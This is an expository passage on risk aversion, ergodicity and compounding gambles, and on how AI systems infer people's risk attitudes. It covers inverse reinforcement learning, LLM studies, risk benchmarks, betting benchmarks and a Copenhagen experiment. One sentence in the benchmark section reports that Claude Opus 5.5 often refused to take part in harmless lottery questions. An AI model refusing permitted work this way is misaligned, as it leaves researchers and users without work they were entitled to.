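# Do one-off gambles reveal the risk preferences people hold when gains and losses compound?

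## One-off gambles, compounding gambles and the measurement of risk aversion

Risk aversion is the tendency to prefer a fairly certain outcome to an uncertain one that is as good or better on average. Economists and psychologists usually measure it by offering people simple lotteries with stated prizes and odds. An AI assistant could similarly watch a person choose between lotteries and estimate how much risk they like to take. Suppose the person then asks the assistant to manage their savings. A lottery ends after one draw, but whatever the person gains or loses on their savings this year changes the sum they have to invest next year. It is therefore not obvious that the assistant can use the lottery choices to decide how much risk to take with the savings.

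### From a choice to a number

A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. In a one-off lottery, a person chooses once between options with stated outcomes and probabilities, with no later rounds. Suppose a person's entire wealth is $1,000. They can keep it or accept a gamble on one toss of a fair coin. They gain $500 on heads and lose $400 on tails, so accepting leaves them with either $1,500 or $600, with equal probability.

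The expected value of a lottery is the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Here it is half of 1,500 plus half of 600, or 1,050. That is more than 1,000, so a person who cared only about expected value would accept. Yet many people turn down bets of this kind, as Collins notes in a blog post. The usual explanation goes back to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who argued in 1738 that each extra coin is worth less to a person the richer they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells his example of a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. It can be sensible for a rich man to buy the ticket but not for a pauper, even though the prizes and odds are the same.

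Bernoulli's idea leads to the utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each amount of wealth. The expected utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of those values. Under expected utility theory, a person should pick the option with the highest expected utility. The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount of money that a person likes exactly as much as the lottery. A risk-averse person's certainty equivalent is lower than the lottery's expected value.

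In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a utility function of this sort exists for anyone whose preferences between lotteries meet four conditions. Abramowitz (2025), in *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria*, sets them out:

- Completeness: the person can rank any two lotteries, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if they like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C.
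- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

Bold and timid people can both satisfy the theorem's conditions, which do not determine how cautious anyone ought to be. The utility scale is also partly arbitrary, since adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes no choice.

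To get from choices to a single number, researchers usually assume that the utility function has a particular shape. The most common is the isoelastic function, where x is wealth:

u(x) = (x^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η), with u(x) = ln x when η = 1

The risk aversion parameter η sets how sharply the curve bends. At η = 0 the function is a straight line and the person is risk neutral, ranking lotteries by expected value alone. At η = 1 the function is the logarithm, and equal percentage changes in wealth count equally, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds as much utility as going from 2,000 to 4,000. Higher values describe more cautious people, and negative values describe people who seek risk. For the coin at a wealth of 1,000, the certainty equivalents are as follows.

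| η | Certainty equivalent of the coin | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,050 | accept |
| 0.4 | 1,010 | accept |
| 0.5 | 999 | refuse, just |
| 1 | 949 | refuse |
| 2 | 857 | refuse |

The switch comes at an η of about 0.49, so one answer shows only which side of that value a person is on. A series of lotteries narrows the range. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, designed a widely used menu of ten paired choices. The safe option pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the larger prize rises from one in ten in the first pair to certainty in the last. Most people start with the safe option and switch to the risky one further down the list. Four safe choices before switching imply an η between −0.15 and 0.15, and six imply one between 0.41 and 0.68. With these small prizes, paid in cash, about two thirds of the subjects made more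 than four safe choices.

The researcher gets those ranges by choosing to treat the prize money as x in the formula and ignoring whatever else the subject owns. A person with logarithmic utility over everything they own refuses the coin if they own only 1,000, as in the coin example, but accepts the same gain of 500 or loss of 400 once their wealth exceeds 2,000. (They accept when (x + 500)(x − 400) is larger than x², which reduces to x > 2,000.) Any estimate of η therefore depends on an assumption about which money counts.

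### The same coin, added and compounded

The coin toss can be described as "gain 500 or lose 400" or as "multiply your wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6". For a person with 1,000, these are the same one-off lottery, so no choice about a single toss can distinguish them. They differ from the second round onward, because the person no longer has 1,000.

After heads, the person has 1,500. The next toss takes them to 2,000 or 1,100 if the rule is to add or subtract, and to 2,250 or 900 if the rule is to multiply. After tails, they have 600, and the stakes under the multiplying rule shrink to a gain of 300 or a loss of 240.

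| Two tosses | Wealth if the coin adds | Wealth if the coin multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 2,000 | 2,250 |
| One head, one tail (either order) | 1,100 | 900 |
| Two tails | 200 | 360 |
| Average over the four sequences | 1,100 | 1,102.50 |

The left-hand column shows additive dynamics, in which each round adds or subtracts an amount that does not depend on current wealth. The right-hand column shows multiplicative dynamics, in which each round multiplies current wealth by a factor, so gains and losses compound. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) suggests a wage earner with no savings as an example of additive dynamics and a person with a lot of invested capital as an example of multiplicative dynamics. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) gives compound interest and the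 spread of infectious diseases as further examples of multiplicative dynamics.

The averages in the bottom row are almost equal, with the multiplying coin very slightly ahead. But a person with ordinary luck, one head and one tail, gains 100 if the coin adds and loses 100 if it multiplies. The multiplying coin's average factor per round is (1.5 + 0.6)/2, or 1.05, a gain of 5%. Its typical factor, with an even split of heads and tails, is the square root of 1.5 × 0.6, or about 0.95, a loss of about 5%.

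This small difference becomes enormous over a hundred rounds. If each toss adds or subtracts a fixed amount, average wealth rises by 50 a round and reaches 6,000. A player with exactly fifty heads also ends with 6,000, so the average describes a typical player well. Collins simulated this version at a tenth of the size, with 10,000 players who each started with $100 and won $50 or lost $40 at every toss. After 100 tosses, their mean wealth was $609, their median wealth was $600, and 87% of them were ahead. However, 5,439 of the players fell below zero at some point, so these results depend on letting players continue while in debt.

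If each coin toss multiplies wealth, average wealth grows by a factor of 1.05 per toss, from 1,000 to roughly 131,500 after 100 tosses. But a player with the typical outcome of fifty heads and fifty tails ends with 1,000 × 0.9^50, or about 5, which is half a percent of the starting amount.

Both figures are correct, and they differ because a few lucky players own nearly all the money. A player needs at least 56 heads in 100 tosses to finish ahead, and about 14% of players get that many. (If gains and losses add instead of compounding, 45 heads are enough, and about 86% of players finish ahead.) More than half of the average comes from players who throw 71 heads or more, roughly one player in 60,000. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) describes the same pattern for the same coin, with almost everyone ending up with next to nothing while a handful of exponentially growing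 fortunes keep the average high.

The result depends on staking everything on each round, one after another. Abramowitz contrasts this with betting on many separate coins at once. A person who split their 1,000 into a thousand stakes of 1, each on its own coin, would almost certainly finish close to 1,050, because the wins and losses would average out. In the sequential game the person must stake the whole sum on every toss, so they get only one sequence of luck, and other people's gains don't make up for their losses.

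Two further terms describe this difference exactly. The time-average growth rate is the rate at which one person's wealth grows over many rounds, as opposed to the average over many people. Its formula depends on the dynamics. Write x₀ for wealth at the start and x_T for wealth after T rounds:

- Additive dynamics: (x_T − x₀)/T, which for the coin settles at +50 a round.
- Multiplicative dynamics: ln(x_T/x₀)/T, which for the coin settles at ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6, or about −0.053 a round.

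The second figure is the logarithm of the typical factor, 0.95. "Settles" refers to the long run. Over more rounds, the share of heads in any one sequence gets closer to a half, so each player's growth rate gets closer to these numbers. After 100 rounds, luck still affects the results enough that one player in seven is ahead.

A quantity is ergodic when its average over many people at one moment equals its average for one person over a long time. Meder and colleagues give the example of gas in a chamber, where the average velocity of all the molecules at one instant equals the average velocity of a single molecule followed for long enough. Physicists sometimes use a stricter definition, but Peters and Adamou mean only this equality. When the coin's payoffs are added to wealth, the change in wealth per round is ergodic, because it averages 50 both across players and over time. When the payoffs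 multiply wealth, the change in the logarithm of wealth is ergodic, but the change in wealth is not. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) point out in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* that wealth itself is ergodic in neither case, because its average keeps changing.

To show how easy the mistake is to make, Peters and Gell-Mann also quote a decision theory textbook. It advises that if a game has a favourable expected value and you may repeat it many times, it is wise to do so, because your money is bound to increase. This advice is sound for the adding coin, at least if the player can survive a spell of debt, but ruinous for the multiplying coin.

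### What a one-off choice leaves open

The logarithm is both the utility function of a person with η = 1 and the transformation that gives the growth rate when wealth compounds. At η = 1, the certainty equivalent of the coin is 949, which is also 1,000 multiplied by the typical factor for one compounding round. Collins notes that maximising expected logarithmic utility and maximising the growth of compounding wealth involve the same calculation. If somebody refuses the coin, an observer cannot tell whether they value extra money less as they get richer or are thinking of the toss as one of many.

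The observer also cannot tell which rule for later rounds, if any, the person had in mind, because both rules fit a choice between 1,000 for sure and an even chance of 1,500 or 600. Most of the evidence on risk aversion has the same gap. Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, observe that almost all laboratory measurements rely on one-off lotteries, which do not show how the participants' wealth would change from round to round.

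Some writers go beyond the claim that evidence is missing. Peters and Gell-Mann hold that a gamble without a dynamic is an incomplete problem, and that the one-off setting properly fits only unusual cases, such as a bet after which the player dies. Abramowitz calls the question of whether to accept a single toss indeterminate until somebody specifies what comes next. This position requires the stronger premise that the person aims to make their wealth grow as fast as possible over time. A person who instead has a utility function over final wealth can compare 1,500, 600 and 1,000 and reach a definite answer.

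This matters a good deal for the assistant with the savings. Suppose the person accepted the coin toss, and their other lottery choices put η at 0.4. Under the isoelastic function, a person responds to a given percentage gamble in the same way at every level of wealth, so the assistant can apply the estimate to compounding rounds. Starting from 1,000, one round has a certainty equivalent of about 1,010, and a hundred rounds, with everything staked on each, have one of about 2,590. The estimate therefore implies that the person should gladly commit all their savings to the hundred rounds, though about 86% of people who did so would end up poorer and the typical one would have 5 left out of 1,000. That could be exactly what this person wants, or the assistant could be seriously misreading someone who found a single toss attractive.

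Some evidence supports the worry. Meder and colleagues and Skjold and colleagues both found that the estimated η rose when the same people moved from additive gambles to compounding ones. Researchers disagree about what a measured η represents, and they hold roughly three views. On the fixed-utility view, each person has one stable utility function over final wealth, and lotteries can measure it. On the growth-rate view, which comes from ergodicity economics, the research programme that Ole Peters leads, the right utility function is also the one people use, and it depends on how wealth changes from round to round. On the constructed-preference view, the task, the display and the options on offer partly produce the risk attitudes that researchers measure.

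## How AI systems infer a person's risk attitude from choices

Even if the fixed-utility view is right and each person has one η, a learning system has to estimate it from choices that include slips and changes of mind. Someone who would normally refuse the coin flip may accept it on a careless day, so a single choice can't show whether their η is above or below 0.49.

### From noisy choices to an estimate of η

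Most methods deal with this by treating each choice as partly random. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, use a standard version. If U(R) is the expected utility of the risky option and U(S) that of the safe one, the chance that the person takes the risky option is

P(risky) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(R) − U(S))))

This choice probability is a logistic function of the difference in expected utility between the two options, so it is one half when they are equally good. β describes how reliably the person picks the better option, from choosing at random at β = 0 to almost never making a mistake at very high values.

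If wealth is counted in thousands, refusing the coin flip leaves the person with 1, and accepting it leaves them with 1.5 or 0.6. With β set to 40 for illustration, the model gives these chances of accepting.

| η | Expected utility of accepting minus refusing | Chance of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.050 | 88% |
| 0.4 | +0.010 | 59% |
| 0.5 | −0.001 | 49% |
| 1 | −0.053 | 11% |
| 2 | −0.167 | 0.1% |

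The likelihood of a value of η is the probability of the observed choices if that value were correct. For several choices, the learner multiplies their probabilities together. It can then report the η with the highest likelihood, but this works badly with only one choice. If the person accepts a single gamble, lower values of η always fit better, which pushes the estimate towards extreme risk seeking.

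Wang and colleagues take a Bayesian approach, which avoids the problem. The learner starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible values of η, and multiplies each by its likelihood. If the five values in the table start with equal probability, the two below the 0.49 threshold have 40% between them. That share rises to 71% if the person accepts the coin and falls to 18% if they refuse. More choices, with different prizes and odds, would narrow the range further.

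Suppose the same person starts two games with 1,000 in each. In one, a coin toss adds 500 or subtracts 400, and they accept the first toss. In the other, it multiplies their wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, and they refuse the first toss. Meder and colleagues and Skjold and colleagues measured a shift in this direction. If a learner records both tosses as "1,000 for sure, or an even chance of 1,500 or 600", the acceptance implies that η is below 0.49, while the refusal of the same lottery implies that it is above 0.49.

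If p is the chance of accepting, the likelihood of this pair of answers is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. So the learner estimates η at 0.49 whatever the value of β, and models the person as equally likely to accept or refuse the coin toss. More data of the same kind doesn't change this. After ten acceptances in the adding game and ten refusals in the compounding game, the best estimate is still 0.49, which gives the twenty answers a probability of about one in a million. A model with η = 0 in the adding game and η = 1 in the compounding game gives them a probability of about 9%. The person was consistent within each game, but a learner with a single η can only treat the difference between the games as noise.

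Some of this conflict comes from treating each toss as if nothing followed it. Take a person with η = 0.6 who cares only about their wealth after five rounds and may sit out any toss. In the compounding game they refuse every toss, because the gamble is equally unattractive to them at every level of wealth. In the adding game they accept the first toss. If it comes up heads, they have 1,500, which is enough for them to accept another gamble between gaining 500 and losing 400. If it comes up tails, they have 600 and stop. The option to continue after a win is just enough to make the first toss worthwhile, because it raises the certainty equivalent of the whole plan to about 1,003, slightly above their starting wealth of 1,000. An observer who looked at that toss alone would infer that this person's η is below 0.49.

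### Learning from sequences of actions

To avoid this mistake, the observer needs a model of what the person can do next. Inverse reinforcement learning includes such a model. It infers a person's goals from a sequence of their actions in a changing environment by looking for rewards that would make those actions the best available. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts instead with a reward for each situation and action, and searches for the behaviour that produces the most reward.

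"Best" usually means the highest expected total reward. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, observe that most methods in the field therefore treat people as risk neutral. This assumption makes the calculation much easier, because the best action then depends only on the person's current situation, and the observer can ignore how much they have already won. If the person has a curved utility function over the total, their past winnings also matter.

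A risk-neutral model can still be fitted to a cautious person, but their caution then shows up in the estimated rewards. *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2019) applied the method to 23 students who pumped up balloons on a screen. Each pump added 10 points to the pot unless the balloon burst, which emptied the pot. The bursting point was equally likely to be any pump from the 1st to the 128th, so a player who knew this and wanted the highest average score would stop at 64. The students averaged 29 pumps, counting balloons that burst early.

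But the students did not know the odds, so they may have stopped early out of caution or because they expected the balloon to burst sooner. The fitted model represented their behaviour as weights on features such as the number of pumps so far and whether the balloon had burst at the same point last time. Those weights may describe the students' play quite well, but they don't provide a measure of risk aversion that an assistant could apply to another task.

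As early as 2017, Singh and colleagues replaced the expected cost with a coherent risk measure, one of a family of formulas that can give extra weight to bad outcomes. One such measure averages the cost over only the worst cases, such as the worst 10% or 50%. Averaging over all cases is risk neutral. They tested the method on ten participants in a driving simulator, who had to follow an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. From about a minute of driving per person, the method inferred driving styles that ranged from highly risk averse to risk neutral. It also predicted the participants' driving better than a risk-neutral model did, especially when a collision was possible.

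In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) drew on prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains. They demonstrated their method on a simple grid world and on a model of ride-sharing passengers facing price changes. They built the passenger model with a company's price and travel-time data.

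Coherent risk measures are poorly suited to the question of compounding because they can't describe someone who becomes more willing to take a fixed bet as they get richer. Adding a sure sum to every outcome must shift such a measure by exactly that sum, so a person who followed it would give the same answer to "gain 500 or lose 400" with 1,000 in the bank as with 100,000. Doubling every outcome must also double the measure, so their answer to "multiply by 1.5 or by 0.6" wouldn't depend on their wealth either.

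### What one environment leaves undetermined

*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) separates a person's task from their attitude to risk. A reward function describes the task, and a utility function U describes how the person values the total reward at the end. The person acts to maximise the average of U(total reward). This extends the fixed-utility view to sequences of decisions.

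They illustrate the model with a choice between €50 for sure and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to be more willing to gamble after earning €1,000 than after earning nothing. To test this, they asked 15 members of their lab what they would do at each point in a five-step task with money rewards. For ten of the 15, the answer depended on how much they had already earned, which the usual methods rule out. Hypothetical answers from a small group of colleagues can't show how common this is, but they do show that the standard assumption fails for some people.

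Lazzati and Metelli then ask how much an observer could learn about U in the best case, where the observer knows the reward function and exactly how the person behaves in one environment. They find that many utility functions usually remain possible. For example, if a person with a wealth of 1,000 accepts the coin gamble, the observer learns that U(1,500) + U(600) is at least 2U(1,000), which a great many curves satisfy. A researcher who assumes the isoelastic formula can narrow these curves to a range of η, but most of that narrowing comes from the assumption.

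This would matter little if all the remaining functions gave the same advice elsewhere. Lazzati and Metelli prove that they need not:

- Two utility functions can explain the observed behaviour equally well and yet have no optimal plan in common once the probabilities of moving between situations change.
- The same can happen when the probabilities stay as they were and the rewards change.
- A plan that is almost perfect under one of the functions can fall well short under the other.

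These results prove that such failures can occur, but not how often they do. They apply to the kind of inference the assistant with the savings has to make, from lotteries that end after one draw to a situation in which each result changes the next stake.

Each additional environment in which an observer sees a person choose can rule out some candidates for U. An observer who knew the person's best plans under every possible set of probabilities and rewards could identify U uniquely, provided that the environments had at least three situations, two actions and two steps. Nobody could collect that much data. This theorem also assumes that the same U applies in every environment. If people's utility functions change with the dynamics, as the growth-rate view holds, there may be no single function that fits all the evidence.

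One of the two algorithms that Lazzati and Metelli propose would return a utility function even if no single function fit all of a person's choices. For each candidate function, it adds up how far the person's expected utility falls short of the best possible in each environment, and it searches for the function with the smallest total. If one function fits everywhere, the total can fall to zero. If the person follows different functions in adding and compounding games, the algorithm would return a compromise, and the total would stay above zero however much data the observer added. A designer would have to check this total, not just the resulting function, to notice that something was wrong with the model.

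### Lottery choices and language-model assistants

AI assistants that learn from a person's lottery choices are still mostly confined to research papers, and people are more likely to meet lottery-like questions in a questionnaire for investors. Developers mostly train the reward models behind chatbots on comparisons of text answers. A rater reads two replies to the same request and marks the better one, and the reward model learns to give the preferred replies higher scores. The usual formula is again logistic, with the difference in scores in place of the difference in expected utility. Few of these comparisons reveal how much risk a particular user wants to take with money.

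Wang and colleagues trained six small open-weight language models to reproduce lottery choices generated from a chosen utility function. When that function was logarithmic, the better of their two training methods produced models that matched its choices on 85% to 92% of new lotteries. Because the generated choices were partly random, even the true utility function could predict only 94% of them.

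The researchers then gave some of the trained models a questionnaire about risk in five areas of life. Training on money lotteries had changed the models' answers about financial risk much more than their answers about health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. People may differ from language models in how they carry their attitudes from one area to another. Still, a developer who trained an assistant on a client's lottery choices could not assume that the risk attitude it learned would extend to medical questions.

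*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports the most direct test with real people. The study tested whether people communicate their risk preferences to an AI agent better by describing them or by making choices. Ellis and Huang recruited adults in the United States through an online platform between February and April 2026. They excluded people who wrote uninformative instructions or pasted in text, which left 267 participants.

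Each person first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, because one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher expected value. Five were hard, with more outcomes or closer expected values. The other six tested for well-known departures from expected utility theory. For example, some people prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, which should make no difference to someone who maximises expected utility.

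With their earlier choices on the screen, participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. Finally, they made their own choices in 13 new pairs. Ellis and Huang gave each person's first 13 choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, and the written instructions to another copy. Participants had a reason to take the first choices and the instructions seriously, because a choice by one of the agents could determine their bonus.

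| What the predictor had | Share of new choices matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| The 13 choices, with an isoelastic utility function and logistic errors fitted to them | 75% |

The difference between 71% and 74% is statistically clear but not large. Over 13 questions, the agent with the choices was right about 9.6 times, the one with the instructions about 9.2 times and the one with no information about 8.5 times. Many of the choices were predictable without knowing anything about the person. The agent with the choices was right 99% of the time on the easy pairs and around 70% of the time on the rest. The accuracy of the simple statistical model in the bottom row was not significantly different from the language model's.

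A few choices provided most of the information. On average, two answers to either the hard questions or the questions that tested expected utility were enough to do as well as the written instructions. The instructions seem to have done worse because people found them difficult to write. When Ellis and Huang had Claude describe each person's preferences from the 13 choices, an agent with that description matched 73%.

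The choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants and the instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. People whose answers departed more often from expected utility were harder to predict by either method, but accuracy fell more with the instructions. Participants also had to decide which of the two agents should act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the better one, which was not significantly better than guessing.

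Wang and colleagues found that example choices in a prompt, even 40 of them, did not steer their models. Their models were much smaller and older than Claude Opus 4.5, which may explain the difference. Ellis and Huang's results were similar when they repeated their analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

Every problem in the new set was still a one-off lottery. Ellis and Huang multiplied the prizes by ten in two of the easy and hard pairs and changed the others only slightly. In the six questions that tested expected utility, they kept the structure but changed the probabilities substantially and replaced the sure prize with a 95% chance of it. The experiment did not test transfer to compounding, so an agent could score 74% and still be completely wrong about how the same people would act if each result changed their next stake. Two theories of a person that make the same predictions about one-off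 lotteries would get identical scores, even if they make different ones about repeated lotteries.

### The risk attitude a model starts with

When an assistant lacks information about a person, it relies on its own tendencies. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, November 2026) measured those tendencies for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The benchmark offers language models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds, and varies the sure amount until the model switches.

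In one version, the gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing, so its expected value is 10. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was clearly risk averse, with a certainty equivalent of 7.6 tokens. The certainty equivalent was 9.3 for GPT-5.1 and 9.5 for GPT-5.6. The sure amounts go up in whole tokens, so a model that gambles when offered 9 and takes the sure amount when offered 10 scores 9.5. GPT-5.6 was therefore as close to risk neutral as the test can show.

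Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are more inclined to calculate the expected value of each option and choose the higher one. Older models came closer to risk neutrality when they could see all the options together or write out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier. If this explanation is right, the trend reflects the models' use of arithmetic more than any attitude to risk. Choosing by expected value would also be a bad habit for a model that has to play the compounding coin, which has a favourable expected value in every round.

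Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is more cautious than most newer models and varies more between situations. Its successor, Opus 5.5, was even more risk averse and often refused to take part. Opus 5 was less stable than three rival models in the benchmark's reported results, although the benchmark's text describes it as substantially more stable. When the researchers repeated the same question, Opus 5's certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, while none of the others exceeded 0.04. Switching between showing the options together and showing them separately changed its answer by about 1.5 tokens and left the other three models' answers unchanged.

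Some models also choose differently depending on who receives the tokens. Opus 5's certainty equivalent was 9.1 tokens when it chose for itself and 8.0 when it chose for a human. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the figures were 9.6 and 7.8. Four of the nine models in this test, including GPT-5.6, showed no meaningful difference. Assistants could therefore differ considerably in how they treat people who don't state their risk preferences.

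The size of the stakes has a similar effect. Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles that paid either 150% or 50% of their expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of the expected value to avoid the gamble at the lowest stakes and about 15% at the highest. If x in the isoelastic formula is the prize money, those figures correspond to an η of roughly 0.4 and 1.1, so no single η describes these models, even in one-off lotteries. Holt and Laury found that people also became more cautious when real stakes rose.

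The benchmark also includes more realistic stories, and the models were again risk neutral in most of them. The main exception was a decision about a teachers' pension fund, where GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, like Opus 5, were strongly risk averse. In one variant, a safe fund returns 6% a year for ten years and a risky one returns either 12% or 2% a year, with equal probability. Opus 5 calculated that the safe fund would multiply the money by 1.79 and the risky one by 3.11 or 1.22, for an average of 2.16. It chose the safe fund and said the main reason was that the pensions it had to pay were more or less fixed.

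Although these returns compound, the story is still a one-off lottery. One draw decides whether the risky fund does well or badly for the whole decade. A person with logarithmic utility over the value of the fund would take the gamble, and refusing it implies an η above about 1.8. A learner that saw only the refusal would record a very cautious client. The explanation that Opus 5 gave concerns obligations that the fund has to meet, which could make the same choice sensible for a client with a much lower η. (A model's account of its reasons may not be accurate, as Mikaelson and colleagues point out.)

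The benchmark's results may not hold in other settings. All its gambles have even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues write that there is "no guarantee" that answers to lottery questions predict what models do when they act as agents.

Other work suggests that the ranking of models by risk attitude may carry over between tasks. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people a drone-flying task, a medical triage task and an investment task. Participants rated the danger in each situation before choosing what to do, so the researchers could tell whether a risky choice came from misjudging the danger or from being willing to accept it. For five of the six models, the order from most cautious to boldest was the same in every task. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the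 other two. The models also showed a narrower range of risk attitudes than the people did. The evidence is limited because the study tested so few models, and it concerns only their ranking, which could stay the same even if all of them became more cautious as the stakes rose.

An assistant might instead guess a person's risk attitude from their background. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, tried this with surveys of 1,307 people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. They gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, each respondent's age, gender, education, income and city, and asked them to predict that person's lottery choices. Both predicted more risk-averse choices than the respondents made, though o1-mini was closer. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

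### Language models in repeated bets

Two recent studies had language models bet repeatedly from the same pot of money. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had them bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The models received past results, player statistics and real bookmakers' odds, and they could write programs to forecast matches. Their winnings or losses on each matchday changed how much they could bet on the next.

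KellyBench is named after the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing the share of one's wealth to stake so that it grows as fast as possible in the long run. For the compounding coin, that share is a quarter of one's wealth on each toss. Heads then multiplies total wealth by 1.125 and tails by 0.9, so one head and one tail together produce a 1.25% gain, whereas staking everything would produce a 10% loss. The benchmark scores the models by the change in the logarithm of their money, which amounts to judging them by the preferences of a person with η = 1.

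Every model lost money on average over five attempts at the season. GPT-5.4 did best with an average loss of 8%, several models were ruined in some attempts, and only three of the 25 runs ended with a profit. The rules required at least one bet per matchday but allowed bets of a penny, so a model could have kept nearly all its money by betting the minimum.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from a poor grasp of compounding. Bookmakers build a margin of about 5% into their odds, and a bettor can grow their money only if their forecasts are more accurate than those implied by the odds. A model that overrated its forecasts would stake too much even if it applied the Kelly formula correctly. The results therefore reflect skill at both forecasting and choosing stakes, and they come from models that newer ones have since replaced.

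*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which six older or smaller models started with $100 on a simulated slot machine. The machine paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so each bet lost 10% on average. Anyone with an η of zero or more should stop immediately, whether they care about average wealth or about growth over time. Depending on the model, 0% to 3% of games ended in bankruptcy when every bet was fixed at $10, and 5% to 72% did when the models could bet anything from $5 to $100.

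Larger bets were only part of the reason. Lee and colleagues found that one model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, went bankrupt in 2% of games when its stake was set at $70 in every round, in 5% when it chose one stake of up to $70 at the start and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose a new stake of up to $70 each round. The model usually stopped after its first loss when the stake was set in advance, but played about 16 rounds when it could change the stake. An observer estimating η would have judged the model fairly cautious under the first rule and reckless under the last, although the machine's odds were the same.

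## Experiments that switch between adding and compounding

To find out whether people treat compounding gambles differently, an experimenter has to let the same people play under both adding and compounding rules, carry their wealth from one round to the next and keep everything else as similar as possible. Skjold and colleagues describe an earlier compounding game by Haghani and Dewey, in which players could stake any share of their money in each round. Players staked about 15% on average, not far from the 20% that would have made their money grow fastest. But Haghani and Dewey had no adding game for comparison, so we can't tell whether compounding made the players cautious or they would have been just as cautious without it.

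Three published experiments do vary the rule. Two took place in Copenhagen, and the third was an online study of students in Brussels.

### The first Copenhagen experiment

Meder and colleagues collected their data in the summer of 2017 and published the results in 2021. The gambling game was part of a brain-imaging study, so participants lay in a scanner and could not take notes or use a calculator. Of the 20 participants, one fell asleep and one did not learn the task. The other 18 were between 20 and 38 years old. Each came on two days, one for the adding rule and one for the compounding rule, in random order. The researchers did not explain either rule or say that the days would differ.

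Participants started each day with 1,000 Danish kroner, then worth about $155, and spent roughly an hour learning how each of nine abstract images changed the amount of money on their screen. On the adding day, each image added or subtracted a fixed sum. These sums ranged from a loss of 428 kroner to a gain of 428, in steps of 107. On the compounding day, each image multiplied wealth by a fixed factor, and the factors ranged from 0.45 to 2.24. Participants saw every image at least 37 times.

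After a break, participants used what they had learnt to choose between gambles. Two images appeared on the left of the screen and, a few seconds later, two more on the right. Each pair was a gamble in which either image was equally likely to determine the change in the participant's wealth. Participants made 312 such choices a day without seeing the results. At the end of the day, a computer picked ten of the chosen gambles at random and applied their outcomes to the participant's wealth. Participants kept the money, up to 2,000 kroner a day.

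In *The Copenhagen experiment*, a blog post written before the results came out, Peters works through one choice from the compounding day. One gamble multiplies wealth by 0.45 or 2.24, and the other by 0.82 or 1.5. The table shows what each gamble does to 1,000 kroner, alongside a similar choice built from the adding day's images.

| Day | Wider gamble | Narrower gamble | Choice at η = 0 | Choice at η = 1 |
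|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding | 450 or 2,240 (average 1,345) | 820 or 1,500 (average 1,160) | wider | narrower |
| Adding | 679 or 1,428 (average 1,053.50) | 893 or 1,107 (average 1,000) | wider | narrower |

A person with a fixed η of 0 takes the wider gamble on both days, and a person with a fixed η of 1 takes the narrower one on both days. Someone who wants their wealth to grow as fast as possible has to switch, taking the wider gamble on the adding day because it has the higher average and the narrower one on the compounding day. When outcomes compound, one good and one bad outcome together multiply wealth by 1.23 with the narrower gamble and by only 1.01 with the wider one.

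A risk-neutral person (η = 0) and a person with logarithmic utility (η = 1) would choose differently in only 25 of the 312 choices. In those 25, participants picked the logarithmic option 49% of the time on the adding day and 72% of the time on the compounding day. Readers can check this shift without fitting a utility function. But it doesn't show that participants were risk neutral on the adding day, because a risk-neutral person would have picked the logarithmic option much less than half the time.

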